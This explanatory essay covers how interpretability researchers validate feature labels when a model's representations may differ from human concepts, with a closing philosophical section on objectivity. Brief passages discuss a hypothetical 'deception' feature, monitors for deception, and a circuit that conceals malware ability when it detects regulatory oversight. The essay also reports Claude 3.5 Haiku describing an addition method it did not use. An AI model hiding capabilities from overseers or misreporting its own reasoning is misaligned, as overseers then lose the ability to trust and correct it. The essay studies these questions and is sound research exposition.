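# Validating Interpretability Findings When a Model's Representations Differ from Human Concepts

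## What an interpretability finding claims

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Engineers choose a language model's architecture and training data, but training sets its billions of internal numbers, and nobody records what those numbers are for. Interpretability researchers try to work that out afterwards, and they mostly report their results in ordinary words. For example, they might report that one part of an image network detects curves, or that one part of a language model tracks whether the text is in French.

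In April 2026, for example, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic reported that the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 contains internal representations of emotion concepts (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*). They listed 171 human emotions, had the model write stories depicting each one, and derived from the stories one pattern of internal activity per emotion. When they artificially strengthened a pattern, the model's behaviour changed.

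Two critical replies appeared within months. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) accepts that Claude has learned to represent emotion concepts but denies that this amounts to functional emotion. In animals, emotions reorganise processing, for instance by narrowing attention or speeding up decisions, and the paper finds nothing like that in Claude. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) suggests that the patterns may instead track the model's situation, such as how tight the constraints are, how likely it is that someone is watching and whether the consequences can be undone. These situations correlate with emotions, and the story method cannot distinguish the two.

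Neither reply disputes that the patterns exist. The disagreement is over whether the emotion words are true of the model or only convenient for people reading about it. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) had already raised the general question of whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of the units that researchers extract from them, or whether those units are "just a convenient post-hoc description", but took no position.

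### Activations, and the tools for reading them

A language model reads text in short pieces called tokens and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a long list of numbers for each token, called an *activation*. Most findings are claims about activations.

A *neuron* is one position in such a list. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) reserves the word for layers where the architecture makes single positions special, typically by applying a nonlinear function to each number separately. In other layers, one could mix all the positions together and undo the mixing in the next layer without changing the model's output.

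The list of neuron values can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with very many dimensions. A *direction* in that space is a fixed mixture of neurons, with a set amount of each. An activation can extend a long way in a given direction or hardly at all. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a result close to "queen".

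A *probe* is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations, for example whether a statement is true. The researcher has to supply labelled examples. A linear probe picks out a direction in activation space.

A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labelled examples. It is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them:

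x ≈ b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + …

Here x is the activation, b is a constant offset, each d is a direction in the dictionary, and each f(x) is the amount of that direction present. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the sum of the amounts, which pushes most of them to zero. Bricken and colleagues applied the method to a 512-neuron layer of a small model, using 8 billion activations to learn dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 directions. Researchers call the directions in a dictionary *features*, a word they also use for neurons and any other unit they take to carry one piece of content. The word or sentence they attach to a feature is its *label*.

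A *circuit* is a set of components and the connections between them that together produce some behaviour. For example, many language models predict C after the sequence A B C A B, and in a small model two components are enough to do this. One copies information about each token onto the token after it, and the other uses that information to find what followed B last time.

Ablation, steering and patching are all interventions. In *ablation*, researchers remove a component's contribution, usually by setting it to zero or to an average value, and measure what the model can no longer do. In *steering*, they add a multiple of a chosen direction to the activations while the model is writing and record how the text changes. In *patching*, they copy an activation from one run into another. For example, patching an activation from "the capital of Italy is" into a prompt about France can change the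 answer from "Paris" to "Rome". This swap tests only what differs between the two prompts, so it can't reveal anything about what they share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

### Why researchers thought networks needed untangling

Describing a model by listing what each neuron responds to is the simplest procedure, but it often fails because one neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in their small model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text, and a neuron in an older image network responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Such neurons are called *polysemantic*.

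The leading explanation is *superposition*, the hypothesis that a network represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap, a feature that is present makes its neighbours look slightly present too. When features are rare, they seldom occur together, and the network can filter out most of this interference. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a toy network that had only two dimensions for five features. When the features were common, the network stored only the two most important. As the researchers made the features rarer, it came to store all five in overlapping directions. They had put the features there themselves, so they knew the right answer.

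*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with two features. Let f₁ be 1 when a text mentions a dog and f₂ be 1 when it is in French, and let each be 0 otherwise. Suppose that each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, and that the network stores only the difference, h = f₁ − f₂. A positive h then means that the text mentions a dog, and a negative h means that it is in French. This reading fails only when both features are present, which happens with probability p², because h is then zero, just as it is when neither is present. The reading recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99 percent when p is 0.01. But it is nonlinear, because it treats positive and negative values separately. Most probes are purely linear, and a linear probe can recover at most half of the variance, however rare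 the features are. A poor probe score therefore does not show that a feature is absent.

A neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. If two features at right angles each align with their own neuron, rotating the pair by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, but the features stay at right angles and no information is lost. Bricken and colleagues give another example. Suppose a single on-off neuron must help to predict the next token, and four equally common situations, A to D, each call for a different token. If the neuron fires only on A, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires on both A and B, the loss falls to ln 2, about 0.69. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron even without superposition.

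In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) consider the superposition hypothesis unestablished for large language models. Some researchers in 2026 also dispute that neurons needed untangling at all.

### Four claims in one sentence

Suppose a sparse autoencoder trained on a chat assistant's activations yields a feature that is strongly active on passages in which somebody lies. A researcher labels it "deception" and reports that the model has a deception feature. The researcher has made four claims in one sentence, and any of them can be false while others are true.

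The structure claim is that the feature belongs to the model and isn't just a product of the tool. A sparse autoencoder returns a dictionary whatever activations it receives, so the existence of an entry is weak evidence for this claim. The claim becomes doubtful if a second autoencoder, trained on the same activations from a different random start, has no matching entry, or has three that each cover part of the feature. Barez and colleagues therefore include agreement across random starts in their proposed standard for evaluation. They also warn that a direction that works may be one of several structures associated with the same concept. If so, it would be defensible to call the direction "a deception feature" but false to call it "the deception feature".

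The content claim concerns what the feature tracks. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of mind between the vehicle of a representation, here the direction in activation space, and its content, the outside condition that the vehicle stands for. Researchers use "feature" for both, so they can easily establish the vehicle and assume the content. Passages in which somebody lies tend to come from crime fiction, courtroom transcripts and quarrels, so the imagined feature might track mistrust between speakers, or accusations, and still be active on nearly every example the researcher looked at. A similar problem arose when Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on whether statements were true and presented the result as access to what a model believes. As Williams and colleagues recount, the philosophers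 Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that the probes often learned features that correlated with truth in the training data but did not carry over reliably to other contexts. The situational reading of Claude's emotion patterns is also an objection to a content claim.

The role claim is that the feature helps produce behaviour in the way the finding implies. The imagined feature could be good at detecting other people's lies but play no part in the model's own. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, expect it to be hard to separate features that recognise deceptive behaviour from mechanisms that cause it. This may be acceptable in a monitor, since an alarm that responds to both will still catch the cause, but it is a much bigger problem for someone who deletes the feature and concludes that the model can no longer deceive. A network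 can also contain information that has little effect on what it does. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites an experiment on the language model BERT in which removing the information that probes had used to identify parts of speech barely changed the model's performance at predicting words. Some experiments do support a role claim. When Marks and Tegmark shifted activations along directions that their probes had linked to truth, the models treated false statements as true and true ones as false.

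The remaining claim is the label claim, that the human word fits the feature. It is easy to confuse with the content claim because both are about meaning. Suppose careful work has shown that the feature is active whenever the assistant is about to withhold something it could have stated, and that ablating the feature makes the assistant state it. It would then be correct to say that the feature represents withholding something the assistant could have stated, but the label "deception" may still be wrong. On the standard philosophical account, as described by Williams and colleagues, deceiving means intentionally causing another agent to form a false belief. Whether language models have intentions is disputed, and the experiment provides no evidence either way.

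The choice of word also has practical consequences. Williams and colleagues imagine three circuits that a researcher might call deceptive, all of which conceal information the model contains. One detects regulatory oversight and conceals the model's ability to write malware. Another suppresses the home addresses of public figures. The third withholds diagnostic information from a user who reports sharp chest pain and directs them to emergency care. An engineer who trusted the label and removed all three circuits would remove two safeguards along with the dangerous one.

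Labels do fail in practice, often before anyone uses them to draw conclusions about a model's intentions. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports many sparse autoencoder features whose automatically generated labels did not match the features' behavior, either when they were active on text or when researchers steered with them.

Shi and colleagues have a finer scale for some of this. The lowest of its six levels requires only that some decoder can extract a feature's value, and the highest requires an account that predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to. The scale separates degrees of structure and role well, but its definitions take the features as given, so it does not cover whether they are named correctly.

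### Tests that start from the human category

Most of the available tests depend on concepts people already have. A probe needs examples that people have sorted in advance, so it can find only concepts that somebody was already looking for, as Sharkey and colleagues point out. Inspecting the inputs that most activate a feature requires no sorted examples, but a reader has to recognize what those inputs have in common and will see it in familiar terms. Circuit research usually begins with a task that people have defined. In steering, a researcher turns up the "deception" direction, and somebody then judges whether the output has become more deceptive. Ablation is a partial exception because the change in the model's predictions can be measured without a label, but this measurement shows only that the feature matters, not what it represents.

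Even the definition of a feature can assume a match with human concepts. Barez and colleagues define a concept so that it need not have a natural human description, but they use "feature" for a representation that corresponds to a human-interpretable concept. Elhage and colleagues avoid this assumption by working with a definition of a feature as a property of the input for which a sufficiently large network would have a dedicated neuron. However, this definition can't be checked directly, because nobody can train the hypothetical larger network.

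Similarly, the researchers in the emotion study chose 171 words, and their method produced a direction for each. It would have produced 171 directions even if the model divided emotions into different categories. The imagined feature could likewise track a category that English has no word for, but that agrees with "deception" on nine out of ten test passages. The label would then score 90 percent, steering would produce text that looked more deceptive, and the researcher would probably attribute the remaining 10 percent to noise.

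## How a model's representations can differ from human concepts

A model's representations can differ from human concepts in several ways. A model may use a category that English has no word for, draw finer or coarser distinctions than people do, or group things by a property that cuts across familiar categories. It may spread a familiar concept over many units, or arrange values around a circle where people expect a yes-or-no category. It may also use a concept that no explanation could convey to a person. Only this last difference would make a correct description permanently impossible, though the others can take researchers a great deal of work to describe.

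Whether a model's representations differ from human concepts depends on what counts as a human concept. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, counts a concept as human if at least one person uses it and can communicate effectively about it. By this standard, "smartphone" became a human concept only recently, and people have probably lost many hunting concepts that were in use 100,000 years ago. Even a concept that only a dozen chemists understand counts. So if a researcher can't find an everyday word for a feature, that is weak evidence that the feature doesn't match any human concept.

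### Finer and coarser distinctions

Speakers of different languages divide the same colours into different numbers of named categories. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, uses this as an analogy for what may happen inside a network. Räz draws on work by Zaslavsky and colleagues, who studied the names that different languages give to the chips on a standard colour palette. Zaslavsky and colleagues could reproduce the categories quite closely by assuming that each language efficiently balances describing colours accurately against using few terms. A network may face a similar trade-off, because it has limited capacity and the classes it must predict determine which distinctions are worth keeping. Räz acknowledges that researchers dispute whether training works this way.

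*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata of the AI startup Goodfire, gives a more direct case. Cammarata trained versions of one image classifier across a 300-fold range of sizes. A single neuron covered many kinds of car in the small versions and split into many neurons for specific cars in the larger ones.

When a model's concept is finer or coarser than a human one, people can usually describe it by adding or dropping qualifiers, or by learning the finer distinction, as birdwatchers do. But they may not notice the difference. Suppose the "deception" feature from the previous section is active only on lies told for gain and never on lies told out of kindness. Every example the researcher inspects is a lie, so the label looks right, but it would lead the researcher to wrongly expect the feature to be active when the assistant flatters someone out of kindness.

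### Groupings that cut across human categories

A grouping cuts across human categories when it includes some members of each of several categories and leaves out the rest. Qualifiers do little to describe such a grouping until someone finds the property its members share.

Freiesleben imagines a network that tells sweaters from shoes. It could use the shapes that define the two classes, or cues that people also use, such as shoelaces. It could also use a texture typical of sweaters, which is a reliable cue that people ignore, or an accident of the training set, such as the background colour. Adversarial examples suggest that networks do rely on cues people ignore. These are inputs altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, to make the network give a wrong answer, such as "gibbon" for a picture of a panda. Freiesleben cites Ilyas and colleagues, who concluded in 2019 that well-trained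 networks learn some patterns that predict the right class in ordinary images but play no part in human vision. It is an open question whether people could learn to understand these patterns.

Some human categories have no shared visual features for a network to learn. *Visual Categorization* (Wang, 2026) discusses experiments in which monkeys generalised many visual rules, such as animate versus inanimate, but failed on culturally defined categories. The monkeys behaved more like networks trained on images alone than like humans.

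When a model groups inputs in an unfamiliar way, those inputs can easily seem unrelated. A comment on the forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical researcher who knows little thermodynamics and is studying a direction that tracks the entropy of a physical system. The direction becomes more active when the system is warmer and also when two separate gases mix, so the researcher concludes that it must be polysemantic. In this case, learning thermodynamics would allow the researcher to recognize that both changes increase entropy.

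### The neuron for cat faces and car fronts

Neuron 55 in layer 4e of InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014, may be a real case of the same mistake. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers took it as evidence that networks pack unrelated things together to save space. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* states that, as far as anyone can tell, the neuron is not responding to something cats and cars have in common.

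Cammarata helped establish this reading as a co-author of *Zoom In* (2020), the paper that made the neuron famous, but withdrew it in the October essay. According to *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese press account of the essay, the neuron detects a V shape. Its value rises for pointed fox faces, jets of flame, the tapering fronts of cars and the V-shaped spray of a fireboat, and falls for balls, wheels and round faces.

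On this account, the tools caused the original error. Feature visualisation produces a synthetic image by adjusting pixels until a chosen neuron is as active as possible. InceptionV1's training set contained so many images of cats and dogs that the procedure tended to add whiskers and fur, which made viewers think of animals. Cammarata's team adjusted the procedure to follow the activations that real images produce. They also examined the inputs that lower the neuron's value most, as a second check on any label.

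The new label explains more than "cats or cars" does, because it covers flames and fireboats and also predicts what the neuron should respond to least. But it must also account for older synthetic images for the neuron, reproduced by Freiesleben, in which a viewer might see cat heads, car fronts or the bodies of bees. AISafety.info also mentions cat legs. A list of V-shaped things that activate the neuron also can't show how many V-shaped things don't activate it. A better test would use V shapes from unrelated objects, along with cats and cars photographed from angles that hide the V.

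Cammarata also revisited the circuit that *Zoom In* had used to introduce superposition. In that circuit, a car feature appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons, and *Zoom In* explained this as the network storing the car there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that nothing in the later layers reads that combination. According to 高, the supposed dog neurons respond to anything that faces the camera and has two symmetrical sides. They looked like dog neurons because the training set had far more dogs than cars, so the synthetic images drifted towards dogs. The team traced the signal and ablated parts of the circuit, and found that the signal feeds into both car and dog classification. This is stronger evidence than the V-shape examples because it concerns what the neurons do as well as what activates them.

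The essay's general thesis goes much further than these two cases, and it has critics. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers the thesis little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of leading models' inner workings.

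Cammarata explains most of the remaining mixed neurons by *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron comes to detect new things during training, each related to the one before. One language-model neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Unlike V-shaped things, which all share a shape, the first and last things in such a chain may have nothing in common, even if every step makes sense. With effort, a person can follow a chain that someone has already traced, but somebody who knew this one only as far as "diy" could not be sure where it would go next, so a correct label might have to be a list.

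### One concept across many units

A network can also encode a familiar concept in an unfamiliar way, with no unit dedicated to that concept.

Freiesleben's main example is network dissection, which Bau and colleagues introduced in 2017. The method compares the image regions that activate each unit with regions that people have marked as showing a particular concept. In one network, up to 37 units matched "airplane". However, the two regions had to overlap by only 4 percent of their combined area to count as a match, and the best examples shown reached only 30 percent. In follow-up work, removing units reduced accuracy on the related class by about 8 percent on average and by 50 percent in one extreme case. Freiesleben takes the small average loss as evidence that the units do not represent the concept. But the loss could also be small because many units carry the same information, so the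 remaining units make up for the missing ones. Removing all 37 units together would help to decide between these explanations.

A concept can also span several layers. Räz cites a transfer experiment by Yosinski and colleagues, who reused some of a trained network's layers and retrained the rest. The network performed worse when they kept only part of a run of intermediate layers than when they kept all of it, which suggests that neighbouring layers had learned features jointly.

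Factual knowledge in language models is often spread across many neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact, so a person could still interpret how the model represented it. Shone and Dunlap looked at both what activates each neuron and what it adds to the output, which can make a puzzling neuron easy to understand. For example, one neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct helps with questions about a password-cracking program and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds "John", which is the author's name and part of the program's name, John the Ripper.

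In principle, researchers can close this kind of gap with more effort, by describing the units one by one or looking for a single direction that combines them, but the description can be very long. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its predictions to stay almost as good. From the smallest to the largest Gemma 3 model, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent, but their number rose about twentyfold. A person might understand each of these neurons and still be unable to keep track of what they do together.

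The amount of spreading may also vary within a model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects overlapping storage in the activations passed between layers, where compression is needed more, but not in the neurons inside the layers. One reason is that overlap everywhere would create too much interference.

### Circles and curves

Most tools look for features along straight lines, which suits a concept that is either present or absent, or that varies in degree. But Goodfire argues that networks often represent concepts as curved shapes with several dimensions, and that sparse autoencoders are a poor match for them.

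The clearest example is a small network that does arithmetic. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In modular addition the count returns to 0 after the highest number, much as a clock starts again after 12. They found that the network places the numbers around circles and adds two numbers by adding their angles. Each circle has a frequency k, and the number n sits on it at the angle 2πkn/113. The network converts the inputs a and b into the sines and cosines of their angles and then combines them according to the identity

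cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

and its counterpart for sines. Finally, it scores every possible answer c by cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) and adds up the scores from all its circles. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer. The network relied on five frequencies. Removing one of these from its computation damaged its performance, while removing other frequencies did not.

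The procedure is easier to follow modulo 12, where 9 + 5 is 14 and therefore 2. With k = 1, the numbers sit 30 degrees apart, as on a clock face, so 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150 degrees. These angles add up to 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2. The score for a candidate answer c is cos(2π(9 + 5 − c)/12). This gives 1 for the right answer and 0.87 for its neighbours 1 and 3, a difference of only 0.13. Adding a second circle with k = 5 changes the scores as follows.

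| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 5 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 7 and 9 | −0.87 | 0.87 | 0 |
| 5 and 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 and 10 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The closest rivals are now 0 and 4, and the right answer scores 1 higher than they do. The near misses on each circle score badly on the other, since 1 and 3 score well when k = 1 and badly when k = 5, while 7 and 9 do the reverse. The gap is a bigger problem with 113 numbers, where a single circle with k = 1 would separate the right answer from its neighbours by only about 0.0015.

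A researcher who searched the k = 1 circle for a "7" feature would find a direction that responds most strongly to 7 and 87 percent as strongly to 6 and 8. If the researcher took the responses to 6 and 8 for noise, they would think the label "7" was roughly right and miss the circular arrangement that makes the addition work.

People can understand this geometry, but they need an equation or a diagram. Some of it is familiar. On the circle with k = 5, the neighbours of 0 are 5 and 7. If the twelve numbers stand for the notes of the chromatic scale, this is the circle of fifths that music students learn.

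Full-sized language models show related structures. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found that three models with 6 to 8 billion parameters represented a number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Two of these periods match familiar concepts, with 10 tracking the last digit and 2 tracking whether the number is odd or even. Patching experiments supported the view that the models use the helices of two numbers to produce the helix of their sum, but Kantamneni and Tegmark could not determine exactly how.

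Curves appear in other kinds of counting too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) examines how a language model predicts where to break a line of text. The model has to track how many characters the line already contains, and it represents this count as a position along a curve.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum, and another worked out that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the one and add the tens. The researchers found no such procedure in their tracing. A person can easily follow the method the model used, but could not have identified it from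 the correct answer or the model's description.

### Concepts that no explanation can convey

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, write C_M for the set of concepts that a model understands and C_H for the set that a human interpreter understands. If C_M lies within C_H, the interpreter can immediately understand every concept the model uses. If it doesn't, some of the concepts outside C_H may still become understandable through effort, translation or a good explanation. An *untranslatable concept*, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an "alien concept", is one that the model uses and that no human explanation can effectively convey.

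By definition, more human effort can't close this gap. However, Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe the concepts as effectively untranslatable in one place and fundamentally incomprehensible in another, which are different conditions. A concept could be effectively untranslatable because its explanation would take four hundred years to read, even if every line were clear. More time or better notation and tools could make some of these concepts translatable, but couldn't make a fundamentally incomprehensible concept understandable.

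The definition also leaves out some of the differences above. A network that adds numbers by representing them on circles and a child who adds on paper both have the concept of 7, so 7 belongs to both C_M and C_H. Comparing the two sets would not reveal that the network and the child encode 7 very differently.

It is hard to see how anyone could show that a particular concept is untranslatable. If researchers repeatedly fail to explain a feature, its concept may be untranslatable, but they may also lack an idea such as entropy, have chosen the wrong units or be using faulty tools. Räz adds that an internal state may sometimes represent nothing. Researchers failed for years to explain the cat and car neuron, and if Cammarata is right, they only lacked a better way of looking at it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that few or no important concepts are untranslatable, but they don't argue for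 this.

### Do people and models find the same things similar?

Even when researchers can't identify a model's concepts one by one, they can compare which things the model and people treat as alike. One reason to expect agreement is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (Huh et al., 2024), which holds that networks trained on large and varied data tend to converge on the same representations. Mineault (2026) explains in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex* that the idea is appealing because sufficiently dense data about the world should be compatible with only one geometry. Later work disputes that the hypothesis always holds.

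Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings*, found close agreement between language models' representations and human judgments of how similar concepts are. For each concept, such as "cat", they generated 400 sentences that contained it and 1,000 about other concepts, and looked in three sizes of a model called Pythia for "expert" neurons whose activity distinguished the two sets. They then measured how much two concepts' experts overlapped, and compared this with human similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. The correlation was 0.70 for the smallest model and 0.79 for the largest, while agreement between people was 0.84. When they instead compared the models' final-layer embeddings of the words, the correlation never exceeded 0.25, so the result depends heavily on which part of the model one compares.

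The expert neurons also reflected human hierarchies. Of the neurons that were experts for all of "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah", 42 percent were also experts for "animal", compared with less than 9 percent in either of two control comparisons. Across ten such domains, the figure ranged from 32 percent for occupations to 76 percent for sports. But every concept in the study began as an English word, so the method, like a probe, could not detect categories that people don't have.

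Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans*, found a larger difference in vision. They used 4.7 million human judgments in which a person saw three pictures, drawn from a set covering 1,854 objects, and chose the odd one out. For the image classifier VGG-16, they calculated which two of the three pictures had the most similar activations and treated the third as the network's choice. They then looked for a small set of dimensions that could predict the choices, and found 68 for people and 70 for the network.

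The overall correlation between human and network similarities was 0.55. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, concerning what kind of thing an object is. The network had a larger share of visual dimensions, such as "round" or "green", and of dimensions that mixed the two types. Four other networks showed the same pattern. Many of the network's dimensions still looked easy to interpret, and the labels people gave them held up in several tests. Heatmaps highlighted the expected parts of images, synthetic images designed to maximise a dimension showed the expected property, and changes to colour, shape or background mostly had the expected effect. These tests did not reveal that many of the dimensions matched their human counterparts only approximately, which Mahner and colleagues found by comparing the two directly. The best pairs correlated at up to 0.80, and the correlations declined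 steadily across the other pairs. A label can therefore pass the usual tests even when the dimension matches the human concept less closely than the label suggests.

Similarity judgments can also concern fine details or broad categories, and the distinction seems to matter for interpretability. *Can Human Perceptual Similarity Alignment Improve Interpretability in Visual Representations?* (Colin, Oliver and Serre, 2026) tested features from six image models on 228 people, using a sparse autoencoder trained on each model's last layer. Participants saw a synthetic image of a feature, pictures that strongly activated it, and heatmaps of where it was active. They then had to click where it would be active in a new picture, and random clicking would score 50 percent. The study also measured how often each model agreed with people about which of three images was the odd one out, where chance is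 33 percent. The fine-grained version of this test used close visual similarity, and the coarse-grained version used different kinds of object.

| Model | Training data | Interpretability (%) | Fine-grained agreement (%) | Coarse-grained agreement (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 83.9 | 50.6 |
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 85.2 | 47.5 |
| DINOv3 | images without labels | 80.0 | 87.8 | 43.3 |
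| CLIP | images with text | 79.7 | 83.5 | 50.7 |
| SigLIP | images with text | 71.4 | 85.1 | 40.8 |
| DINOv2 | images without labels | 71.0 | 86.8 | 41.9 |

Coarse-grained agreement predicted interpretability (r = 0.84, p = 0.04), but fine-grained agreement, which was high for every model, did not (r = −0.41, p = 0.42). A correlation over only six models is fragile. DINOv3 and CLIP were almost equally interpretable even though their coarse-grained scores differed by more than 7 points. The task also measures whether people can locate a feature, which they may be able to do without knowing what it represents.

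None of these studies can show that a model and a person encode things in the same form, because very different encodings can produce the same similarities. One reason is that different properties often go together. Vegetables tend to be green, so a system that groups objects by colour and one that groups them by kind will both put many vegetables together. Only the first will put a green car with them, but a few such cases hardly affect a correlation over thousands of pairs.

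Even perfect agreement on odd-one-out questions would not show that two systems have the same units. Suppose one system describes objects with two units, the first for whether a thing is alive and the second for whether it is large. A horse is (1, 1), a mouse (1, −1), a truck (−1, 1) and a spoon (−1, −1). A second system has the same points but rotates the axes by 45 degrees, so the horse is at (1.41, 0), the mouse at (0, −1.41), the truck at (0, 1.41) and the spoon at (−1.41, 0). Rotation changes no distance or angle between objects, so the two systems would give the same answer to every question. But the second system has no unit for "alive" or "large". Its first unit separates the horse from the spoon and is zero for the mouse and truck, while its second separates the mouse from the truck and is zero for the horse and spoon.

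The rotation loses no information, but a researcher would find and try to label a different set of units. To fix the axes, Mahner and colleagues required each object to have few active dimensions and no negative values. They chose these constraints partly to make the dimensions easier for people to interpret, so the resulting axes may not be the ones the network uses.

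## Objectivity from a perspective and the view from nowhere

A sceptic can turn these differences into a general argument against describing networks in human words:

1. A description is objectively correct only if it holds from no particular standpoint.
2. Human concepts belong to a particular standpoint, that of creatures with human senses, interests and history.
3. Some neural networks sort the world differently from people.
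4. So no description in human concepts is objectively correct of those networks.

If the argument is sound, no further testing could justify a label such as "deception", because the mistake would be using human concepts at all.

If the first two premises are true, nobody can give an objectively correct description of a volcano or a thermostat in human concepts, any more than of a network. The argument doesn't depend on networks differing from people, though that difference makes the problem easier to notice. Citing the difference also creates a problem for the sceptic, because "this network sorts objects differently from people" is itself a description of a network in human concepts. Davidson (1974) made a similar point in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* about the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, who held that the Hopi language contains a view of the world too foreign to line up with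 English, but used English to convey what Hopi sentences mean.

### How detached an objective description has to be

Thomas Nagel's 1986 book *The View from Nowhere* treats objectivity as a matter of degree, so a view can be objective without being from nowhere. In a passage that the economist Amartya Sen quotes in *Objectivity and Position* (1992), Nagel counts one view as more objective than another if it relies less on the individual's makeup and position in the world, or on the type of creature the individual is.

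Nagel's lectures *The Limits of Objectivity* (1979) had already described how people move along the scale. Someone steps back from a view of the world and forms a new one, which includes the old view and its relation to the world. Physics did this in three steps, which a ringing bell can illustrate. First, the listener recognises that the sound results from the bell's effect on the ear. Second, the bell also rattles a nearby window, and would do so with nobody there to hear it, so whatever causes the sound need not resemble what the listener hears. Third, the listener describes that cause as a pressure wave with a certain frequency, in terms that a deaf physicist could use. Nagel thinks that creatures with quite different senses could share our physics, as long as they were rational and could do mathematics.

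But the procedure leaves things out. The physicist's account of the bell doesn't include what ringing sounds like to anyone. Nagel's best-known example, recalled in the New York Review of Books, is that we could know all about the brain mechanisms behind a bat's sonar without having any idea what it is like to use it. Nagel proposes a wider kind of objectivity that treats human experience as one kind among many, but expects even this to be incomplete. Stepping back can also make an account worse because, in Nagel's words, "not everything is better understood the more objectively it is viewed". In *A Passion for the Beyond*, a review of the 1986 book in the London Review of Books, Bernard Williams accordingly describes Nagel's objectivity as a style of understanding, not a way in which some things exist and others don't.

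Williams's own idea comes closer to the sceptic's standard. The *absolute conception* is a representation of the world "as it is anyway". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams*, it "includes, explains, and rationally interrelates all other possible representations". It would use only concepts that depend as little as possible on our perspective, so that investigators very different from us could also arrive at it. It would include mass and charge but not green, since other investigators might have different eyes.

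However, Williams thought that claims outside the absolute conception can be true. The philosopher Hilary Putnam stresses in *Bernard Williams and the Absolute Conception of the World* that Williams accepted both that grass is green and that we know it is. The sceptic therefore has to choose what "objectively correct" means. If it means "true", Williams would reject the first premise. If it means "part of the absolute conception", the argument shows only that a perfected physics would not contain the word "deception", which is no reason to distrust the label.

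Human concepts also vary in how much they depend on a human standpoint. "Mass" depends on it very little, "green" depends on our eyes, and "cruel" depends on what we care about. Putnam describes someone who studies how people use "cruel" without sharing the concerns behind it. This person could predict that people will apply the word to torture, but would be baffled when people called an apparent kindness subtly cruel. "Deception" is probably more like "cruel" than like "mass", which is a good reason to test the label on difficult cases but doesn't show that the label must fail.

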